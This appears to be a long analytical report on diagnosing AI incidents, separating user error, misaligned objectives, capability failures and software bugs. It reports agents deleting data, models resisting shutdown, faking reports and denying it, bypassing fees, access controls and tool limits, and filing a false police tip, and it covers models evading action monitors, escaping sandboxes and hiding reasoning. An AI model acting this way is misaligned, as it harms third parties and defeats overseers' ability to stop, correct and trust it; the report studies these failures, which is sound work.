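Ren and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. They recorded which problems anyone had reported for a device, not why its manufacturer recalled it. Only one more recalled device had usage problems than had software problems, and a device could have both. After accounting for other characteristics, the team estimated that devices with usage problems had 3.33 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The team found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

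The table also lists usage and interface problems separately. If a confusing screen leads a doctor to use a device wrongly, the event could go in either row. So even a precise figure for usage problems would not show how many of them a better design could have prevented.

The 2026 review *From model failure to system harm* confirms that reports about AI devices, like those about drugs, can't provide a reliable estimate of how often harm occurs.

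### Vague instructions and broad permissions

A pump given the same settings should always run at the same rate. An AI agent, however, has to interpret what its user wants, so the user's instruction may explain only part of the result.

Suppose a manager at the clinic tells an agent to "clear out last year's appointment files", meaning archive them, and the agent deletes them. The vendor might blame the wording of the instruction. Investigators could test that by asking 20 office workers what they would do if given the same instruction. If nearly all of them would archive the files, the instruction was clear enough and the agent misread or ignored it. If the workers disagree, the instruction was ambiguous, but the agent could still have asked before doing something it couldn't undo. The manager's wording fully explains the deletion only if most of the workers would have deleted the files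 too.

The agent also needed permission to delete files. An administrator may have granted it access to everything when a narrower setting would have been enough. To find out why, investigators could watch other administrators install the agent. If the installer selects full access by default, or if the agent keeps failing under the narrower setting, many administrators will probably make the same choice, which would point to a design defect. If most of them choose narrow access and this administrator dismissed a clear warning, the administrator's decision explains more of the incident than the design does.

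Excessive permissions explain how the agent could delete the files, but not why it did. The same is true of the Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database, so an entry that gives only "excessive permissions" as the cause would be incomplete.

### Over-reliance and invented court cases

Over-reliance means trusting a system's output more than its reliability justifies. The clinic's nurse may have done this, but the assistant's usual performance would have encouraged it. If the assistant doubles one dose in 1,000, a nurse will see an average of 999 prescriptions without that error for each one with it.

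Careful checking also takes time. If each check takes a minute, nurses handling 10,000 prescriptions a day would together spend about 167 hours a day looking for ten doubled doses. A vendor that advertises the assistant as a way to save time should expect some nurses to check less carefully. The vendor could make checking easier by highlighting any dose that differs sharply from the patient's last prescription.

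Researchers can measure over-reliance by adding known errors to simulated prescriptions and counting how many of them nurses catch with and without the highlighting. If nurses catch 40% of errors on the ordinary screen and 90% with highlighting, the ordinary screen is a large part of the problem. Vendors could also monitor how quickly people approve drafts in real use. MedTech Intelligence's *The Human Side of AI Medical Devices* argues that manufacturers may miss early signs of misuse and over-reliance if they don't monitor how clinicians use a system.

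The same problem arose in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a reply that it was.

The original filing fits the FDA's definition of a use error quite well. The lawyers did not expect the cases to be fake, and the software's failure would not have reached the court if they had looked the cases up. But they stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed, which is partly why the court fined them. A chatbot's misleading answer can help explain the first mistake, but it explains much less well what the lawyers did once they had a specific reason to check.

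Someone could record the filing as a failure to follow instructions, because chatbots commonly warn users to verify important information. Safety engineers usually regard such warnings as the weakest protection. They prefer to remove a hazard or build in a safeguard, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. A legal research tool could, for example, check each citation against a database of real cases before displaying it. Requiring that of a general chatbot would be harder, because its developer doesn't know which answers will end up in court.

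### What use should a developer foresee?

A device manufacturer following the IEC standard begins by specifying how people will use its product. For an infusion pump, it can list the likely users, places and tasks fairly completely. The developer of a general-purpose AI system can't do this, because people use the same system to write poems, plan meals and interpret blood tests. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) gives guidance on applying risk management to devices that use machine learning, but it excludes large language models and generative AI.

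A use can be foreseeable even if the terms of service forbid it. The developer's advertising, its usage data, and any similar past incidents are better evidence of what it could foresee. OpenAI, for instance, clearly foresees conversations about suicide, since it has estimated how common they are, even if it never set out to build a product for people in crisis.

Deliberate abuse can be foreseeable too. The Californian police officer who reportedly misused a licence-plate reader apparently got the result he wanted, so he didn't make a use error. But a vendor can foresee that some officers will search for people they know, and could require a case number for every search and alert supervisors to unusual patterns. The officer is responsible for his deliberate abuse, but the vendor may still have been able to prevent it.

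There are good arguments for holding users responsible. They often know things the developer can't, such as whether an answer is for a school essay or a court filing. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has a professional duty to do so. If users face no consequences, they have less reason to check, and other people may be harmed by their mistakes. Designing for the least careful user can also add restrictions that block legitimate work and frequent warnings that people soon learn to click through.

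The main reason to change the design is that it does more to prevent the next incident. Disciplining one nurse leaves every other nurse using the same screen, while a better screen protects all of their patients. Users of an AI model also can't see how it produced an answer or how often it fails on similar questions. Users who expect blame are less likely to report their mistakes, which makes design flaws harder to find.

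If the aim is to prevent harm, the case for a design defect is stronger when many competent people make the same mistake and the developer has a practical way to stop it. The user's conduct matters more when most people avoid the mistake, or when the user ignores a warning about the specific case at hand. Responsibility can also shift over time. After the publicity about invented citations, lawyers had less excuse for failing to check them, and developers had less excuse for being surprised by the problem.

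## How can a misaligned objective be told from a capability failure?

A nurse's haste or a confusing screen can explain how the doubled prescription reached the patient, but not why the assistant drafted it. If engineers have ruled out a bug, the assistant was either pursuing something other than the right dose or trying to find the right dose and failing.

### Two ways to learn the wrong objective

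In specification gaming, a system scores well on the objective its developer wrote down without doing what the developer meant. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players. The clinic's assistant would be doing the same if it had learned to seek clinicians' approval.

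Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the developer rewards the right thing. The training examples fit more than one goal, the system learns an unintended one, and nobody notices until conditions change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. The assistant could go wrong in the same way if it had trained only on prescriptions from careful doctors. The goals "write the right dose" and "write what this doctor would write" would earn the same reward in training but lead to different drafts at a clinic where one doctor habitually prescribes too much.

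Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies harm caused by an AI system as misalignment if the system knew that its developer would not want the act, and as a mistake if it did not know. For example, an AI agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake, while a system that gives its overseers convincing answers it knows to be wrong is misaligned.

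Knowing that an act is unwanted and having the wrong objective usually, but not always, go together. The agent in the coin game competently pursued the wrong goal, but it had no notion of what its developer wanted, so it can't have known it was acting against those wishes. An assistant might aim for the right dose, fail to work it out, and present a guess as certain. The wrong dose would be a capability failure, while the false confidence would be misalignment by DeepMind's standard.

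DeepMind's question is still worth asking, because a system that knows its act is unwanted may hide it, and reminding it of the rules may not help. Concealment is therefore some of the best evidence that a system knew its act was unwanted. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI agents, describes a case study in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it. Poor accounting skills don't explain the overwriting or the denial.

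Most incidents leave no evidence this clear. A system's actions depend on both its goals and its beliefs, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same action. An assistant that aims for the right dose but wrongly believes the patient's kidneys are healthy will write the same prescription as one that knows the kidneys are weak but aims for approval. To tell these cases apart, investigators have to change something and see whether the prescription changes.

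### Five tests, and how each can mislead

The table shows what each test would probably reveal about the doubled prescription.

| Test | If the assistant seeks approval | If it doesn't know about kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct it that the right dose matters more than approval | Doubled doses may continue | Doubled doses continue |
| Change what the reviewers accept | The drafts change to suit the reviewers | The drafts stay the same |
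| Ask it directly what dose suits a patient with weak kidneys | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Use a more capable model with the same training rewards | Doubled doses continue, perhaps with better justifications | Fewer doubled doses |
| Read its reasoning | It may mention what reviewers approve | It ignores the kidneys or gets them wrong |

Clarifying the instruction may not distinguish a misaligned objective from a capability failure. If the failure continues, the instruction may have left the system's objective unchanged, or the system may be unable to do the task however it is instructed. If the failure stops, the system had probably misread what people wanted, though the new wording may have fixed only the case it mentions.

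In one example from Anthropic's investigation of its security-exercise incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic found that the model went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, which suggests that it had mistakenly believed it had permission. But the model had almost never questioned that belief before attacking, so Anthropic also called its behaviour reckless. A system that could have checked but didn't has no obvious place in DeepMind's division between knowing and not knowing.

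Asking a system a direct question can show whether it has the necessary knowledge. During its incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Researchers then showed the same outputs, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate instances of the model, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model could evidently recognize the evidence, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation of what it did.

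Passing a short test does not prove that a system can do the same thing in the middle of a long task, just as a nurse who knows the right dose in an exam may still miss an error at the end of a double shift. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A model that fails a test may also be able to do better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

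When a system reaches the same outcome by varied means, this suggests that it is pursuing a goal. When Mythos 5 could not get an account it needed one way, it tried others until one worked. Random errors rarely produce this pattern. However, any capable agent will try several ways to do its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond the exercise. The problem was what it was willing to do to complete the exercise. Investigators who see this pattern still have to establish what the system was pursuing and whether anyone had prohibited the means it used.

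Comparisons between models of different ability are hard to interpret when the models' training also differed. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A capability failure should become less common as models improve, but the newer models had also been trained differently, and Anthropic found that adding alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind the incident. Isolating the effect of ability would require models of different sizes trained on the same data with the same rewards. Even that comparison could mislead if the larger model sought approval and was only better at writing bad drafts whose flaws reviewers couldn't find.

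### Consistent and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, proposed a way to measure part of the difference. They put the same question to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The share of error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence:

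error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For example, suppose the right dose is 10 mg and three assistants each draft the same prescription four times.

| Assistant | Drafts (mg) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| C | 10, 10, 10, 20 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 25 | 75% |

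Assistant A is reliably wrong, B is erratic, and C is usually right. Hägele and colleagues associate errors like A's with consistently pursuing the wrong goal. They compare errors like B's to industrial accidents and call a system that makes such errors a "hot mess".

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability a model assigns to each option.

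The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so the team also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent, although about as accurate on average.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

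Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. A clinic could therefore have the assistant draft each prescription several times, which would help with assistant B but not assistant A. This approach would not help after an agent has already deleted a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail inconsistently than through steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. However, their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 80 to 2 and variance from 20 to 8, the model improves on both, but its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%.

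A more serious problem for classifying incidents is that bias doesn't show that a system has a misaligned objective. An assistant that knows nothing about kidney disease would double the dose every time, just like assistant A, and so would one whose input lists the morning dose twice because of a bug. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a science question 30 times in a row, that looks more like a misconception than a goal.

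Variance doesn't rule out a misaligned objective either. Suppose a system takes a harmful action with probability p, and score each run 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The right score is always 0, so the squared-error version of the formula gives:

error = p, bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), error-incoherence = 1 − p

Any rare act is therefore classed as almost entirely "incoherent", however purposeful it is. An agent that carefully sabotaged its operator in 1% of runs would have an error-incoherence of 99%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. That gives an error-incoherence of 79%, which shows only that the model did this in a minority of runs.

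The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, which left little room for specification gaming, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developer intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it could dominate where developers specify objectives badly, because greater capability would not close it. An assistant trained on clinicians' approval has a badly specified objective of this kind.

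### Did models resist shutdown or misread their instructions?

The best-known dispute over these explanations began in 2025 with experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems. Palisade gave models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It counted a model as resisting if the model still managed to answer later problems. Some models did this by interfering with the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

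*The Law of Stop* reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models, some of which resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more cautiously that most of the results for twelve of the models could count against widespread resistance.

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not clearly told which took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. A model acting to preserve itself should have resisted under either wording, so the result favours misread instructions over self-preservation as the cause.

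Palisade responded with further experiments that made the instruction clearer, moved it, and changed what the models were told about the shutdown. Clearer wording often helped, but Grok 4 and o3 still interfered in some runs, and Palisade concluded that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation. Models were more likely to resist when told they would never run again. Most were also more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over user messages.

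Neither ambiguous instructions nor a drive to survive easily explains why resistance went up when the instruction had higher rank. The higher rank should have reduced any ambiguity, and a stable drive to survive wouldn't obviously depend on where the instruction appeared. A habit of finishing tasks, strong enough to override some instructions but not others, fits these results better than either explanation alone. Ambiguous instructions remain the best explanation for the models that complied once the priority was clear. But a model that resists after an unmistakable instruction is putting the task ahead of its developer's ability to stop it, which is a misaligned objective even if the model has no drive to survive.

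*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's trials support the first claim but provide much less support for the second, because they involved simple problems and no comparable stakes.

### The actions on live websites

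The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 are well suited to these tests because the company described the models' tasks as well as their actions. It sorted the actions into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

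Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a Philadelphia police form to send a tip that it might have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police department's system marked the tip as spam.

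A misaligned objective is a poor explanation for the false police tip, even though the tip looks like deception. The model made only one submission, and there is no sign that it gained anything or tried to make the police believe the tip. The rule against entering personal data is a simpler explanation for the empty name and contact fields than an attempt to hide. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. If so, the model failed to recognize that a real person might read the tip, and its instructions failed to prevent the submission.

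Engineers could check this by running the model on a disconnected copy of the page. In one set of runs, they could forbid form submissions. In another, they could mention only that detectives read every tip. If that information is enough to stop the submissions, the model can apply the relevant judgement but didn't do so unprompted. If the model keeps submitting forms after being told not to, a gap in its instructions doesn't explain the behaviour.

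*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports another case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step. Unclear instructions may not explain this. If the model had been told to stop before submitting, investigators would need to know whether it had lost track of that instruction or had put completing the form first.

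Most of the other actions required considerable skill. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic calls the shared pattern "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

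Persistence passes the test of varied means, since the models faced different obstacles and got past each one in a different way. A lack of technical ability can't explain the behavior when the models succeeded at something difficult. The best-fitting objective is to complete the task even when a restriction stands in the way, which is misaligned if the models recognized the restrictions. They probably recognized some more often than others. A fee is hard to mistake for anything but a condition of access, but a token in a settings file that anyone can read might look like permission to use it.

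Engineers could rerun each case with an added instruction not to bypass payment or access controls, and separately ask the model whether its workaround was allowed. If the model identified the workaround as forbidden but used it anyway, it probably didn't do so by mistake. Anthropic says its view of these cases may change with further analysis. It has also built tools that blocked every described action in tests, but blocking an action doesn't explain why the model attempted it.

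### Why reasoning traces are becoming weaker evidence

An investigator could try to tell the two apart by reading what the model wrote while it worked. This works only if the model wrote down the reasoning that mattered and did not shape what it wrote to suit a reader or to justify what it was going to do anyway. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests indicating that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

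Models can now solve much harder problems without writing anything down. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, graded by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, while the models AISI had tested before solved problems rated at about six minutes at most. Deciding to get around a fee takes far less thought than a 40-minute problem, so a model could make that decision without leaving a written trace.

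Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only cases where models were asked to omit content. How often they do so unasked in ordinary use is unknown.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when it is extensive. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled Anthropic at first. When Anthropic later tested software that monitors models by reading their reasoning, the same claims caused it to miss the incident. The model's answers to follow-up questions were no more reliable, because it was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them.

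Traces can still be very informative. In several places, when Mythos 5 came across signs that the internet was real, it wrote that its next step would work either way. This is good evidence that it didn't care whether the internet was real, because a model that was merely confused would have little reason to write that.

The Bayesian method that drug assessors use shows why a trace with signs of a misaligned objective is still useful evidence when a trace without them has become almost useless. Suppose that, before reading the trace, an investigator considers it equally likely that an assistant was seeking approval or that it lacked knowledge. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the assistant mentions reviewers' approval in 60% of traces if it is seeking approval and in 2% if it lacks knowledge.

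| How often an approval-seeking assistant mentions approval | Chance that it seeks approval, if the trace mentions it | Chance that it seeks approval, if the trace doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 10% | 83% | 48% |

If the assistant usually leaves approval out of its reasoning, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the investigator's estimated probability of a misaligned objective only from 50% to 48%. A trace with nothing suspicious in it was once moderate evidence of a capability failure, but an investigator can no longer give it much weight without knowing how much that model leaves out of its written reasoning.

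### Which verdicts are possible without the reasoning

Two of the tests, clarifying the instructions and asking the model directly, rely only on the model's behaviour. Together they can support a conclusion that neither could support alone.

| Does the system get it right when asked directly? | Does the failure stop when the instructions are clear? | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unclear instructions, or a failure to understand them |
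| Yes | No | Misaligned objective, or poor reliability on long tasks |
| No | No | Capability failure |
| No | Yes | Capability failure that the extra information made up for |

The second row is the hardest to resolve. One way to do so is to remove what the system might gain from the unwanted act while keeping the task equally long and difficult. If the assistant gets the dose right in equally long sessions where nobody approves drafts, poor reliability is an unlikely explanation. Each answer in the table also needs many replays, because an occasional failure can be absent from a few by chance and seem to have stopped.

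Models that recognize tests could undermine any of these verdicts. Anthropic examined internal signals in Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, clarifying an instruction could appear to fix a failure that would continue in real use.

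Action logs also have gaps. AISI asked models to escape from simulated restricted environments under a monitor that tracked only their actions. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figures don't describe the released product, but investigators can't assume that an action log with no alarms means nothing happened.

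DeepMind's division depends on what the system knew, which is the hardest thing to establish from behaviour alone. Researchers can look inside the model, but Anthropic says its readings of Mythos 5 gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies. An investigator can often confirm from logs and permissions that an action was unauthorized without deciding whether it began as a mistake or a strategy.

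On the scale drug assessors use, the police tip is a "probable" capability failure, to which a gap in the instructions contributed. The unpaid database query is a "probable" misaligned objective if the model had clear notice of the fee, and a "possible" one if it didn't. Concluding that the model knew the query was unwanted would require more evidence, such as an attempt to hide it or a correct answer about the rule just before the model broke it.

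## How can an implementation bug be recognised, and when does it lead to the other failures?

An implementation bug can look like either of the other failures. Suppose the clinic's software sends the assistant the morning dose twice. The assistant answers correctly when asked directly what dose suits a patient with weak kidneys, yet it keeps doubling the dose however clearly its instructions are worded. The only fault is in the code that delivers the records, but this combination usually suggests a misaligned objective. Engineers therefore need to rule out a bug before they interpret any test of the model's goals or knowledge.

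### Three signs of a bug, and where each fails

A failure is more likely to be a bug if it starts suddenly after a change, appears only on certain hardware, request routes or software versions, or stops after a repair that doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

The sudden start of a failure is hard to date when nothing crashes. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes silent failures, in which a server reports success and passes its health checks while the answer is wrong. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of 929 bugs in the software that runs language models, where over 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong outputs. The first complaint may come days after the change that caused the failure. A sudden start could equally come from a change in the model's skills or objective rather than a bug, because a new model also arrives suddenly.

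A failure confined to one place is better evidence of an implementation bug when the same weights also run elsewhere. If the assistant doubles a dose on one server and never on another, given identical inputs and enough runs, the weights can't be the whole explanation. But a bug in shared code affects every server. A capability failure can also look confined. For example, a model that handles long documents badly will fail mostly on the route that carries them.

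A successful repair can mislead an investigator about the cause of a failure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained that its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins because a reward used in training had favoured them. To suppress the habit in its coding tool Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt, and it published a command that removes the instruction. An investigator who saw the mentions stop after changing only the prompt might conclude that the old prompt was faulty, even though the habit was in the model's weights.

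### Three faults that looked like a weaker model

In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Some suspected that the company was throttling the models or had quietly changed them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic traced the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. The table combines details from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

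| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a different length of text | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September | Weaker answers, with 16% of requests affected in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Odd characters and broken code |
| A compiler error on TPUs disrupted a shortcut for finding the likeliest next words | Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests, 26 August to 5 September; also Opus 3 | Poorer choices of words |

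From 26 August to 2 September, all three faults could affect Sonnet 4, so two people using it on the same day could see different symptoms while a third saw none. The routing fault began on 5 August but grew much worse from 29 August. Anyone looking for a change just before the wave of complaints would have missed the original change, which came about three weeks earlier.

Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Average scores also hide this kind of fault. Suppose a model normally solves 90% of coding tasks but only 60% when requests take the wrong route, and 5% of requests do. Its overall score falls by only 1.5 percentage points, to 88.5%.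 On a test of 1,000 tasks, two runs of a model without the fault would differ by at least that much about one time in four. If engineers instead ran 50 tasks on each route, they would expect 45 correct answers on the right route and 30 on the wrong one, a gap that chance would very rarely produce.

InfoQ quotes a sharper criticism from the engineer Mike Hearn. He noted an apparent absence of unit tests, which check whether one piece of code returns exactly the right result, and thought Anthropic was relying too much on further evaluations. He has a point about the compiler error, because a test could have compared the shortcut's choices with an exact calculation instead of trying to detect a slight decline in the quality of essays or code.

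The varied symptoms made the reports confusing, but they also helped engineers separate the faults, because each fault affected a different combination of models, dates and hardware. On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had resolved two faults and said detailed user reports had helped isolate them. Its postmortem eight days later described three faults. The repairs changed the routing, server settings and word-selection code and left the models' training unchanged.

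A second episode, in March and April 2026, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to its coding tool:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. The code cleared it on every later turn as well, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices. A fix followed on 10 April.
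- On 16 April it added an instruction limiting the length of Claude's replies. Tests that removed lines of the prompt later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The API, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected, so the weights were unlikely to be the cause. But the memory bug was hard to find because staff often used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most of the sessions where they might have seen it. Finding and confirming it took over a week.

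Only the memory fault is a bug in the ordinary sense. The effort setting worked as Anthropic intended, but users disliked the trade-off. The length limit also worked as written but had an unwanted side effect. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, according to InfoQ (2026). Without the company's account, an annotator could easily have attributed this change to lost skill or to a learned preference for quick results.

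### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, twice blamed offensive behaviour on something outside the model. In May, Grok began answering questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that has no evidence behind it. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, as Gizmodo reported. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

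In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the chatbot, saying it had added outdated instructions to the model's input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time, and singled out three instructions for Grok: not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

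The two episodes look alike from outside, but only the second fits the word "bug". In May, Grok followed a prompt that told it to give a specific response on a political topic. That is more like the police officer's use of the licence-plate reader than a software fault. In July, according to xAI, the old instructions came back by accident.

xAI also called the July cause independent of the underlying model, which its evidence doesn't establish. If the posts stop when engineers remove a line, the line contributed. The model may have contributed too, since another model might have read the same line without praising Hitler. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, as Maginative (2025) reports. Experts quoted by Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive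 things on X?*, likewise thought that training and instructions had both played a part. Days before the faulty update, xAI had also deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

The New York Times ran a replay that can isolate the prompt's effect, putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API with system prompts from different dates. By the 11 July version, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. A version for businesses without those prompts gave more neutral answers. This is good evidence that prompts alone could shift the political slant of Grok's answers, though it didn't test the antisemitic posts. Measuring how much the model itself contributed to those posts would require giving the three instructions and the same posts to several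 other models.

The effects also outlasted the repair, because articles and jokes about what Grok had written under the faulty instructions remained online. Grok 4, released just after the July incident, had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" joke. xAI gave this explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), and changed the prompt again.

### What 150 diagnosed incidents can tell us

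Individual cases don't show which faults are common. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems made of several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that answers from them. They took 97 from postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymized company reports. Every incident had a documented root cause and had either affected users or alerted on-call staff. They excluded incidents with external causes, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had made the incident worse.

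Two researchers coded every incident separately, recording where the failure began, how it spread, how and when someone detected it, and its root cause. They then merged their codes into 23 kinds of failure in five categories.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | An outdated index returns irrelevant documents |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | The model invents facts when its context is poor |
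| Tool | 29 | 19.3% | A slow outside service holds up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | A failed step repeats endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Two components encode the same text differently |

Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling differences, so the figure doesn't show how often two people would reach the same answer alone. The categories also describe places in the system, so they don't correspond exactly to the three AI causes. Paul and Nandy report that generation failures often stem from bad retrieval. At one company, a scheduled job switched the model used to index documents without updating the matching part that handled queries. For nine days, the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents, which would have looked to a user like the model inventing things.

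Requiring a documented root cause is reasonable in a study of causes, but it favours causes that are easier to document, such as bugs, which often leave a change log and a working fix. An engineer who can't tell whether a model lacked skill or pursued the wrong goal may close the case without an explanation. This distorts the mix of causes just as unequal reporting rates do. The shares in the table describe only diagnosed incidents, and nobody knows how much they differ from the shares among all incidents.

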